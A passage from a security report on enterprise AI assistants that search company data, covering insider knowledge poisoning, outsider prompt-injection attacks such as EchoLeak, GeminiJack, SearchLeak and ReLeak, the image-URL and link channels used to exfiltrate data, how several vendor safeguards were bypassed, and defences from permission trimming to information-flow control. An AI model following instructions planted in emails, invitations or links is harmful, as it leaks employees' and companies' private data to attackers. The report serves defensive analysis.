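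Microsoft still advises users to use their own judgement to check Copilot's answers. Bob can do this fairly easily if the answer links to a report he can open. If Eve has suppressed the citation or deleted the file, he has to search for the sales figures himself, and he may not realise he needs to.

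## Outsiders whose documents and messages reach the workplace index

Eve needed a company account to save her false sales report, but a stranger can send an email without one. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's mailbox along with her files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to what it searches for her.

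Outsiders can also use calendar invitations. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security hid an instruction in an invitation's description. Google's Gemini reads those descriptions to answer questions about a user's schedule, so the instruction could have exposed private meeting details. Google has since mitigated the flaw. A file shared from outside the company can reach the index too, if the assistant searches files shared with the employee.

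In these cases, no employee has to choose the document. The mail server in effect uploads it, and the server accepts most messages that get past the spam filter. An email normally affects only the answers its recipients get, but the sender can write to every address they can find. Outsiders also risk less than Eve because they have no job at the company to lose.

An outsider can use this route to plant false statements, such as new bank details for a supplier, but most published attacks are designed to steal data.

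### The three parts of a data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that this kind of theft needs three things: attacker's text that reaches the model, model access to private data, and a channel that carries data back to the attacker. Without that channel, the model might obey the attacker and collect an employee's passwords, but only the employee would see them.

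An attacker can get data out even if the assistant doesn't have permission to send messages. As in AgentFlayer, the model can write a password into the address of an image. The employee's browser then requests the image from a server whose log the attacker can read. An ordinary link can also send the password, but only if the employee clicks it.

Willison lists 14 earlier cases of such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data left the system.

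### EchoLeak

Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft in January 2025 and made it public on 11 June. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how an attacker could steal company data with one email.

The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask Copilot, so Copilot might never retrieve an email about only one subject. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on different workplace subjects, such as leave and staff training, and repeated the instructions in each. Once the system splits the email into passages, each section can match a different question. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't report how often.

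Copilot placed the email in the same prompt as the employee's own material. In the email, the attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in that prompt, which could come from her files, messages or earlier chat.

**A channel out.** Copilot put that information into the address of an image, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically.

Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps:

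| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block text that contains instructions for the AI | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Take links to outside sites out of answers | The filter missed an alternative way of writing links and images |
| Browser allowlist | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request |
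| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | The email asked its recipient not to refer to it |

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything. She still has to ask Copilot something first, as with AgentFlayer.

Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability*, says customers can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting existed before the fix, Ravia's claim is wrong. It may have been added with the fix, though. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public accounts, mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options of this kind.

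GCVE (2025), a database of software flaws, lists two severity scores out of ten for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711): 9.3, or critical, from Microsoft and 7.5, or high, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both organizations rated the attack equally easy, assuming that the attacker needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also assumed that the attack reaches beyond the flawed component and does slight damage to integrity.

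Microsoft began fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished in May. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips alternative links and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft told Aim Security that the flaw had affected no customers.

### GeminiJack

On 8 December 2025, Noma Security published GeminiJack, a similar attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise. Noma also sells AI security products, and most public accounts of the attack rely on its report.

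An administrator chooses which sources Gemini Enterprise can search, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs. The system can then use those sources to answer every user's questions, as Noma explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An attacker could add text to those sources by sharing a Google Doc or sending a calendar invitation or an email, according to the Noma report quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*.

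The planted text took effect when an employee's ordinary search retrieved it. It contained instructions for Gemini to search the company's data for terms the attacker had chosen and put the results in an image URL, as in EchoLeak. SC Media reports that Noma demonstrated the theft in a video.

Noma said the attack required no clicks and set off no traditional security tools. As with EchoLeak, the first claim is true only in a limited sense, because TechNadu notes that an employee still had to run a normal search. The second claim is plausible, because a browser loading an image looks like everyday traffic, but Noma is the only source for it.

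Google's response supports the central claim that the flaw existed. Google confirmed receiving the report in August 2025, worked with Noma on a fix, and changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work. The description of these changes is too general to show which of the three parts Google removed.

### SearchLeak, where the attacker sends a link

*SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis in June 2026, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. The attacker sends an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft page, with a request to Copilot written into the link's address. When she clicks it, Copilot carries out the request as if she had typed it, so the attack doesn't involve a planted document.

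The request is for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into an image's address. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes that are valid for a few minutes. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image commands in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The browser's allowlist permitted requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address.

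The harm resembles EchoLeak's, but the link changes the question instead of adding anything to the knowledge base. The attacker's text therefore doesn't have to outrank any documents, and keeping outside emails out of the index wouldn't stop the attack. But each victim has to click the link, while a planted email can sit in a mailbox until somebody asks a question that retrieves it.

SearchLeak still needs all three parts of a data theft, because Willison's first part covers any way an attacker's text can reach the model, not only contributed documents. Blocking the channel that carries data out works against both kinds of attack.

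The distinction is less clear for assistants that remember things between conversations. TechRadar's August 2026 article *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports on CoSnitch, another Varonis attack on Copilot, which combined malicious links with text planted in the assistant's memory. If a link can save text that the assistant uses in later answers, then the link is also a way for outsiders to add content.

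Some products have both weaknesses. PointGuard AI's *RovoBlast Turns Enterprise AI Search Into Data Exfiltration* describes two attacks on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. Both attacks became public in August 2026. One used a link and the other a planted document.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's record for SearchLeak, labels the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5. The scoring matches the NVD's for EchoLeak, except that it takes into account that the victim has to click. If Microsoft had scored both flaws this way, their scores would have differed by one point instead of 2.8.

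### Isolated bugs or a lasting weakness

Microsoft's record lists SearchLeak as "fully mitigated", with no action required from customers. That treats it like most software bugs, as a single flaw with a single fix. Noma, by contrast, calls GeminiJack "an architectural weakness", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Ravia likewise says EchoLeak relied on design flaws that other RAG systems share.

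Noma and Aim Security have a commercial reason to say this weakness will last, because they sell protection against it. Aim Security's page on EchoLeak recommends the company's own guardrails. But later events mostly support their claim.

In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began with an email the victim didn't need to open, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer. As in EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved the email during a legitimate request.

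| Attack | Made public | What the outsider sends | How the data gets out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Email | Image fetched through a Teams service | May 2025 |
| GeminiJack | December 2025 | Shared document, invitation or email | Image | By December 2025 |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Link | Image fetched through Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | December 2026 | Email | Image address, link to a saved file, or code | September to November 2026 |

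Each repair may well have closed the channel it was meant to close. But 18 months after EchoLeak became public, outsiders could still give Copilot instructions by email, and researchers had found new channels for getting data out. One of the ReLeak attacks got data past a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox.

Microsoft has published other Copilot flaws of the same general type. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025, scored 9.3. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists one from March 2026, scored 5.3, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) lists one from May 2026, scored 7.5. OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists another from May, scored 6.5. These short entries don't include how the attacker's text reached Copilot, so it's unclear how many of the flaws involved an outsider's document.

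A count of flaws can also mislead, because researchers look harder at popular products. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes EchoLeak, SearchLeak and an earlier link attack called Reprompt as three disclosures in six months, each bypassing the protections added after the last. That overstates the pattern, because EchoLeak and SearchLeak were a year apart and Reprompt affected the consumer version of Copilot, not the workplace one.

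Some evidence suggests that safeguards make attacks harder. EchoLeak had to get past several of them, and Varonis says SearchLeak needed all three of the weaknesses it exploited. Combining several flaws takes more skill, and the vendor can stop the attack by fixing one of them.

Still, the researchers seem right about the cause. A faulty image filter is an ordinary bug, but it matters here because the model may follow instructions in a stranger's email, and none of these repairs has reliably stopped that. Customers also remain exposed until each repair is made, which took about four months for EchoLeak.

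### Demonstrations and real victims

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. Microsoft's record for SearchLeak lists no exploitation, Cato knows of none for ReLeak, and PointGuard AI found none publicly confirmed for Rovo. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider stealing data from a real company through an email, invitation or shared file.

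*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) offers a scale for such evidence. Level A is a controlled experiment, level B is security-relevant behaviour in a real product, and level C is a confirmed attack or compromise outside the laboratory. EchoLeak, GeminiJack and SearchLeak fit level B best. They are stronger evidence than the poisoning experiments on researchers' own copies of Wikipedia because the attacks worked on products that companies were using, though they don't show that criminals have used the attacks.

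The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a victim could easily miss the theft. Reddy and Gujral note that EchoLeak would have looked to the employee like a broken image or link. The answer wouldn't have named the email, and the request to the attacker's server could have come from Microsoft's own machines.

Microsoft says EchoLeak affected no customers. Its statement deserves more weight than a customer's failure to notice anything, because Microsoft can examine its server records. But Aim Security's page relays the statement without explaining how Microsoft checked. On 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak, though evidence may have emerged later.

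Attackers are trying related methods elsewhere. CraftedSignal (2026) cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, says that attackers are now using injected instructions against AI systems in production, and that this has led to stolen data and passwords. The Google figure doesn't establish that, because it counts planted instructions, many of which may never have reached an assistant or affected what it did. It also covers web pages, not company mailboxes.

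### Separating outside text from company data

The most direct control is to keep outside messages out of the material the assistant searches. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table of defences, they mark this control as unable to stop a zero-click theft. They ran no experiments, but the argument in their text is more convincing because an email that never enters the prompt can't affect the model's answer.

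This control would make the assistant much less useful to people who work mainly with outsiders. A salesman couldn't ask it what a customer had agreed to last month, and a recruiter couldn't use it to search applicants' emails. It can also miss copies when an employee forwards a stranger's email to a colleague or saves its attachment in SharePoint, because a filter that checks only the sender may treat the copy as internal.

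A less restrictive version lets the assistant use outside email only when the user asks for it, and then keeps internal documents out of the same answer. The purchasing manager could ask for a summary of a supplier's email, and the model would have little private data to leak while reading it. But the assistant couldn't tell her whether the offer fits her department's budget, which may be what she most wants to know.

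**Labelling** keeps outside text in the prompt but marks it as untrusted. PC-Tablet's *Microsoft Fixes Flaw Where Hidden Text Prompts Force Copilot To Leak* reports that Microsoft has introduced "spotlighting", which helps the model distinguish a user's request from other people's content. Labelling leaves the assistant more useful than exclusion does, but it depends on the model treating the marked text as untrusted. Ye and colleagues found that models often use a text's style to identify its source, so a model might still follow an email written like an instruction from the user.

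**Screening** tries to catch malicious text before the model acts on it. Microsoft has its injection classifier, and Google Cloud includes a tool called Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise that screens prompts and responses. Screening costs users little as long as false alarms are rare, but an outsider can keep trying. Willison considers a detection rate of 95% a failing grade in security. If a filter misses 5% of malicious emails and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

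$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The search would still have to retrieve that email, so the chance of a successful theft is lower.

### Closing the channels out

A product can refuse to load images from outside addresses, which would have blocked the channel that leaked data automatically in EchoLeak, GeminiJack and SearchLeak. Users would lose pictures from other websites, but a workplace assistant can usually answer without them.

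Allowing images only from approved sites is a compromise that can fail, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak show. The browser checks only the first site it contacts. If that site fetches a second address on request, the data can reach a server that isn't on the list. Varonis therefore advises companies to look for approved sites that fetch addresses supplied by users. It also recommends cleaning each part of an answer before the browser displays it, because checking the finished answer is too late.

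Links are harder to give up because displaying outside addresses as unclickable text makes it more tedious to check a source on the web. If an assistant keeps clickable links, an attacker may only need to make one look worth clicking. Researchers also look for alternatives when a vendor closes the usual channels. Tenable's researchers, for example, searched for another way to get data out after finding that Gemini no longer displayed outside images and links as it once had.

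One such method works even if the model can't write data into a new address. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT's connections to other apps. The attacker supplies a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opens them in the order that spells out the stolen text, and the attacker reads it from the sequence of requests. A rule against altered addresses wouldn't block this, because the model uses each address exactly as supplied.

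As assistants gain new abilities, attackers get more possible ways to take data out. Running code and saving files both helped them do this in the ReLeak attacks. A company that doesn't need those features can switch them off if the product allows it, but the assistant then can't do tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet.

Closing every channel that could send data out would not stop an outsider from planting a false statement, such as the wrong bank details, because that attack doesn't use those channels.

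## What access controls can and cannot limit

Copilot broke no access rule when it used Eve's false sales report to answer Bob. Eve had shared the report with Bob, so he could open it, and permission trimming correctly left it in his search results. But nobody had decided whether a junior saleswoman should be able to influence what an executive learns about regional sales.

Most access controls in RAG systems limit what people can read, while knowledge poisoning depends on what people can write.

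### The right to read and the right to write

A shared file usually has one list of people who can read it and another, often shorter, of people who can edit it. Permission trimming uses only the list of readers. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define a secure search as one that returns only the documents in the set

$$\{d \in D : \mathrm{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

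where $D$ is the collection, $q$ the question, $\theta$ a minimum relevance score, and $P(u, d)$ the decision on whether user $u$ may have document $d$. The people who can edit $d$ don't appear in this condition. A false document meets it as long as it is relevant and the user may read it.

*AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Weeger, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes access control as returning only information the user may access. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing company AI, does look for sources with little authority, but in a separate component from the permission check. Published defences also rarely address who can add documents. Xu and colleagues count four defence papers that protect the knowledge base itself, compared with 19 on access control and confidentiality and 33 on defences that act during or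 after retrieval, when a false document would already be in the index.

An assistant that respects everyone's permissions is safe from some risks. A salesman who asks about the chief executive's pay won't get an answer from a payroll file he can't open. Without a permission check he might well get one, because search ranks documents by relevance. When Arceo and Narsing tested a search without such a check, it leaked data belonging to another customer or department in 98% to 100% of attempts.

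Trimming search results by permission only stops the person asking from seeing data they aren't allowed to read. In EchoLeak, the employee was allowed to read the data that leaked, and the attacker exploited that access.

Trimming can even help someone who plants a false document. Suppose the real plan for office closures is in a file that only HR can open, and an employee posts an invented plan on a page that everyone can read. When a colleague asks which offices will close, trimming removes the real plan, so nothing in the prompt contradicts the invented one. The company can't solve this by loosening the permissions, because it has good reasons to keep the real plan confidential.

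### Opposite rules for secrecy and integrity

Computer scientists worked out this difference in the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model, designed for military secrets, gives every person and document a secrecy level. People may not read documents above their own level or write to documents below it. The restriction on writing stops a person with top-secret access from copying secrets into a document that people with less access can open.

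In a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity (cited in *SAFE-Mem*, a 2026 paper on AI memory). The levels in his model represent trustworthiness. A person or program may not read data below its own level without dropping to that level, and may not write to anything above its level, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

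| Model | Protects | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | Secrecy | Not above your level | Not below your level |
| Biba | Integrity | Not below your level, unless you drop to it | Not above your level |

Suppose a finance director can read almost everything in her company, including interns' project notes. Bell–LaPadula allows this, since information may flow up to people with more access. Biba's rules forbid it, because an intern's mistake or lie can flow up into a budget decision. An assistant that answers her from everything she can read therefore follows Bell–LaPadula's reading rule but breaks Biba's. People with the widest access to documents have the most possible sources of false information, and they often make the largest decisions.

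A company can't judge how trustworthy a document is by how secret it is. An anonymous complaint can be confidential but false, and a press release can be carefully checked even though it is public.

Applying Biba's reading rule strictly would be impractical because a finance director has to read what junior staff report. When she reads an intern's note herself, she can allow for who wrote it, but this is harder when an assistant has merged the note with ten other passages.

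### Counting the possible writers

One way to measure the risk is to count the people who could plant something. Define the *exposure* of user $u$ as the number of distinct accounts that can write to at least one document $u$ can read:

$$E(u) = \Big|\bigcup_{d \in R(u)} W(d)\Big|$$

Here $R(u)$ is the set of documents $u$ can read and $W(d)$ is the set of accounts that can write to document $d$. Each account appears once in the union, however many documents it can edit.

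In this invented example, the finance director's assistant searches three places:

| Place | Accounts that can edit it | Accounts not yet counted |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wiki | 550 | 550 |
| Project site | 90 | 45 |
| Finance folder | 12 | 5 |
| **Exposure** | | **600** |

If the company answers finance questions only from the finance folder, her exposure on those questions falls from 600 to 12. In Arceo and Narsing's notation, this adds a third condition, $W(d) \subseteq A$, where $A$ is the set of accounts approved to write about finance.

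To see how much this could matter, suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of planting something false, because its owner is dishonest or somebody has stolen the password. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one attempt in a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 45\% \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - 0.999^{12} \approx 1.2\%$$

The 0.1% is a guess, but for any small rate the risk falls by a similar factor.

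An assistant limited to the finance folder would miss answers stored elsewhere, such as a project manager's note on the project site that an invoice is in dispute, or the sales team's latest forecast on the wiki. It might tell the director that it found nothing, or answer from last quarter's forecast in the finance folder, which was correct when written. The company could show her results from other places under a separate heading. She would then know that the text came from outside the folder, but the other 588 accounts could again influence what she reads.

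Exposure is a count of accounts, not of the people who wrote the text. If one of the 12 editors saves a supplier's spreadsheet in the folder, the supplier's text can end up in the director's answers even though the supplier has no account. A connector may use a single account to copy in text written by hundreds of people.

The measure also does not work for email, because a mailbox has no list of permitted writers. If the assistant searches the director's mail, the number of employees is a poor indicator of her exposure.

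### When the attacker can read less

Companies can also limit what a potential attacker can read. RoyChowdhury and colleagues again timed how soon Copilot's answers changed, this time with an attacker who could read only 250 of the 500 true documents on the subject.

| Attack | Malicious documents | Attacker can read 500 | Attacker can read 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress other documents | 5 | 336 s | 587 s |
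| Suppress other documents | 50 | 406 s | 615 s |
| Suppress citations, with other documents already suppressed | 5 | 87 s | 176 s |
| Cause refusals, with other documents already suppressed | 5 | 104 s | 205 s |

The restriction slowed every attack but stopped none. In the first row, the attacker had to wait about four minutes longer, which hardly matters if the file stays on the drive for months.

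The paper doesn't explain the delay, and Eve's right to read Alice's files shouldn't affect what Copilot retrieves for Bob. The paper also gives only one time for each set-up, with no measure of how much the times varied, so the delay could have had another cause.

Limiting what attackers can read might help, but this experiment couldn't detect that because its malicious documents used fixed phrases, which work without any knowledge of the true documents. CorruptRAG mentions the correct answer in order to dismiss it, so Eve would find it harder to imitate if she couldn't read Alice's figures.

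### Filtering before or after ranking

A search system can remove forbidden passages before or after it ranks them. Suppose an employee can read 2% of a company's passages, and that relevance is unrelated to permissions. If the system picks the 50 highest-scoring passages and then removes the ones she can't read, one will remain on average, and about 36% of the time none will. If it removes the forbidden passages first, it can give her the 50 highest-scoring passages she can read. In practice, filtering after ranking should lose fewer passages than in this example, since people mostly ask about their own work.

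A system can filter passages by permission before or after the search. Either way, users won't see passages they aren't allowed to read, provided the filter finishes before any passage enters the prompt. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it receives, so a forbidden passage must never reach it. They recommend databases that filter during the search, because filtering afterwards misses more of the relevant passages as the collection grows.

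Filtering after ranking may also let an attacker block answers. The attacker could write many highly relevant passages that the victim isn't allowed to read. These would fill the top places, the filter would remove them all, and the system would tell the victim it had found nothing. The attack would be hard to notice because the victim could never open the documents responsible.

Either order is only as reliable as the permission records it uses. An index may hold an old copy of these records, for example between updates from a synced connector. An operator could check permissions for the few selected documents in the original store before the assistant uses them. This would slow each answer slightly, and the assistant would have to leave documents out when the store was unavailable.

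Trimming also enforces permissions that were set by mistake. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe such mistakes as very common in companies with thousands of employees. A salary spreadsheet accidentally left open to everyone may go unnoticed for years in a folder that nobody browses, but an assistant can find it as soon as somebody asks about pay. A folder accidentally left editable by everyone is harder to notice because it doesn't cause secrets to appear in answers, but it raises the risk that anyone who can read the folder will get answers based on a planted document. A company that reviews its permissions before introducing an assistant should check who can edit as well as who can read.

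### Separate indexes for separate customers

A company that serves several customers from one system can give each its own index, so that no customer's searches reach another's documents.

A shared index can do the same if each passage carries a label with its owner and every search filters by that label. This works only if the labels are right and no part of the software skips the filter. In Arceo and Narsing's design, the system assigns the labels when documents enter and doesn't allow later changes. In their tests, the permission check eliminated leaks between customers and added little delay. They work for Red Hat and tested the design in an open-source framework that they present in the same paper, so independent tests would be useful.

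Separate systems are safer if someone forgets a filter, but they cost more to run. If 50 customers each need their own copies of three models, the operator runs 150 copies instead of three. Arceo and Narsing argue that customers can safely share the models as long as only permitted passages reach the prompt. An operator could therefore avoid most of the extra cost by separating the indexes and sharing the models.

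None of this protects customers from their own employees or from documents that every customer receives, such as a product manual the operator loads into all 50 indexes.

A permission check on the search can miss other ways an assistant gets data. An agent may open files with its own account, which might have wider access than the user's. A long conversation may still contain passages the user has since lost access to. Arceo and Narsing recommend rechecking permissions at every turn and passing the user's own rights to each tool the agent uses.

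### Checks at each step of a graph search

Some systems combine ordinary search with a *knowledge graph*, a network that links documents to the people, products and companies they mention. The graph helps answer questions that draw on several documents, but following its links can also bypass a permission check.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, gives the example of an engineer who asks which systems a login service depends on. The search checks her permissions and returns documents from her own company. The system then looks up the login service in a knowledge graph and follows a link to a supplier that several companies use, and from there to a different company's confidential incident report. It doesn't check her permissions for documents it reaches through the graph.

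Thornton measured how often at least one forbidden item entered the prompt:

| Collection | Ordinary search | With the graph | With a check at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented company documents | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 0% | 69.5% | 0% |
| 887 sections of US company filings | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

The 95% is partly due to the design of the invented collection, in which Thornton deliberately included names that several companies share. By the paper's figures, an average of 16 to 19 of the roughly 110 items in each prompt were forbidden. The Enron result is better evidence that the problem arises naturally, since real employees wrote those emails. The company filings share fewer names, so there were fewer links to follow. All these figures measure what entered the prompt, not how often a model would repeat it.

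These leaks happened without an attacker, but a contributor can create more of them. Someone who adds 15 passages that mention names from both their own company and another creates new links between the two, which increases what that person can read. Checking permissions at every step of the graph search stopped these attacks too.

That result depends on correct labels. If uploaders could choose the owner or secrecy level of their own documents, they could bypass the check, so Thornton assumes that the system assigns both. The paper also reports no leaks when up to 5% of the labels were wrong, which is surprising because a confidential document mislabeled as public should pass the check. The test may have used the same faulty labels to decide what counted as a leak.

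Even if every label is correct, the check only covers whether a user is allowed to read a document. A false document that the engineer is allowed to open would still reach her through the graph, possibly in answer to a question about something else.

### Why a model shouldn't make the access decision

Because keeping permissions up to date is tedious, an organization might instead describe each job in plain language and have a language model decide who may know what. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, December 2025) tested a system of this kind. A model receives a description of the user's role and decides whether to allow the question. If it does, the system retrieves documents and writes an answer, which the model also checks against the role.

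The researchers had no suitable company data, so they used spell descriptions from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. The knowledge base held 603 of them, and each type of character could ask only about its own spells. A correct system would block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128.

| | ARBITER, best model | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 85% | 91% |
| F1 score | 89% | 93% |
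| Forbidden questions blocked | 91% | 98% |

The F1 score combines the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked with the share of its blocks that were justified. ARBITER's results imply that it answered about 24 forbidden questions and refused about 35 legitimate ones. The fixed rules let through about five forbidden questions.

The gap could be wider in a company. The fixed rules sometimes failed because the model's training data covered the game, so it could describe a spell without retrieving anything. That data is much less likely to include a company's unpublished salaries, so if the rules kept the payroll file out of the prompt, the model would have little to reveal.

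The four models tested were small (the best had 14 billion parameters), and a leading model of 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But ARBITER puts the user's message into the same prompt as the instructions for judging it, so a user could try to talk the model into allowing the question. The paper's test questions include indirect and ambiguous requests but no deliberate attempts to do this. A user who is refused can also reword the question and try again, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same result, whatever the wording.

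Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that their system may not suit classified documents or heavily regulated finance, where even a few leaks are unacceptable. They also didn't measure how much the extra checks slow down each answer. A model could still be useful as a second check after fixed rules, for example to detect a salary in a file that everyone can open. Because it could only refuse requests that the rules had already allowed, its mistakes would block some useful answers but wouldn't expose any restricted files.

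### Restricting what the assistant does after reading

*Information-flow control* comes closest to applying Biba's rules to an assistant. The system labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records which sources influenced it.

In a simple labeling scheme, data is either trusted or untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual rule for combining them: anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Before the assistant uses a tool, a program outside the model checks the labels. The program can also block data from being sent unless every recipient is allowed to read it.

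Suppose a purchasing manager asks her AI assistant to read a supplier's email. From then on, the program running the assistant treats everything in the conversation as untrusted. The assistant can still summarise the email, but it can't send messages or approve payments. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward her contracts, the program blocks the message even if the model doesn't recognise the attack and tries to follow the instruction.

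Unfortunately, the label never improves. If the manager next asks the assistant to email a colleague about lunch, the program blocks that too. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- FIDES and CaMeL, two systems from 2025, store the email's text in a variable, a named container that the main model can pass to other tools without reading it. Its own context stays trusted, so it can keep using tools.
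- *APPA* (2026) opens a separate, confined session to read untrusted text and returns only a restricted result to the main conversation.
- *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes controlled exceptions. Endorsement lets a particular piece of untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose, such as following outside installation instructions. Declassification permits a particular release of confidential data.

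Test results against injected instructions are good. FIDES blocked every attack in its own benchmark evaluation, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In APPA's evaluation, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, that is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%. These results apply to the attacks and policies the researchers chose, and a badly written policy could perform much worse.

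APPA's scores for usefulness ranged from 64.2% to 91%, depending on the test. An unprotected agent would fail some tasks too, so the protection doesn't cause the whole shortfall. But an assistant that completes only about two thirds of its work would annoy many users, and a company might then switch the protection off.

Part of the downside comes from *label creep*, where a result picks up the labels of inputs that didn't affect it. If an assistant reads a supplier's email and then a calendar, a cautious system may treat a date from the calendar as untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the other labels. It removed more label creep than the alternatives in its evaluation, and when the researchers combined it with a policy like that of FIDES, none of 34 attack calls got through. The sample was small, and a wrong estimate could remove a label that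 would have stopped an attack.

The larger limitation is that these systems mainly control actions. Eve's attack needs no action, because it succeeds when Bob reads a false answer. *APPA* makes a related point about its confined sessions. The main conversation can require a result in a fixed format, such as yes or no, but a session that has read a malicious document can still return the wrong one, so it could answer "yes" for a supplier that isn't certified.

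A company also has to decide which documents to trust. Trusting everything that employees write would give Eve's report a trusted label. Trusting only documents with a few approved editors would exclude her report, but also the staff wiki and most project sites, so the assistant would constantly run into restrictions. In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues wrote that the work of managing labels had kept such systems from being adopted. A system could save some of that work by setting each document's integrity label from its list of editors, which the store already keeps.

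### The same control on different routes

A control that works well for one contribution route may do nothing for another:

| Control | Uploaded files | Public wikis | Workplace repositories | Outsiders' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission trimming | Keeps a private file out of other people's answers | No effect, since everyone can read the wiki | Hides closed files but not false ones that the reader can open | Limits an email to its recipients' answers |
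| Answering only from a restricted folder | Excludes uploads | Excludes the wiki | Cuts the number of possible writers | Excludes messages unless an editor saves one there |
| Separate index per customer | Keeps one customer's file from reaching another | No effect if every index copies the same wiki | No effect between colleagues | Limits a message to the customer who received it |
| Information-flow control | Limits what a stranger's file can make the assistant do | Limits actions but not false answers | Works only if colleagues' files count as untrusted | Can block theft but not false bank details |

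For uploads and email, read permissions limit how many people a document can mislead, but they don't protect its recipient, who may be the attacker's target.

On a public wiki, the operator doesn't control who can write. It can only choose which pages or versions to copy, so access controls within the company offer almost no protection.

Changing permissions could achieve the most in workplace repositories, because the company controls both lists. It could start with a few subjects where a wrong answer would be costly, such as payments and pricing, and have the assistant answer questions about them only from folders that few people can edit. Staff could still write about these subjects elsewhere, and the assistant could still search those documents for other questions. But the company would need a way to decide which questions are about payments. If software classifies questions by their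 wording, an employee who asks where to send a supplier's money might still get an answer from the staff wiki.

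## What provenance tracking can and cannot show

If an employee pays a supplier's invoice into the wrong account because an AI assistant gave her false bank details, her company will want to know where those details came from. *Provenance* is the record of where a passage came from, who wrote or changed it, when, and how it reached an answer. Access controls limit who can plant a false document, while provenance mostly helps people judge a document or clean up after a false one.

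### Four records of one passage

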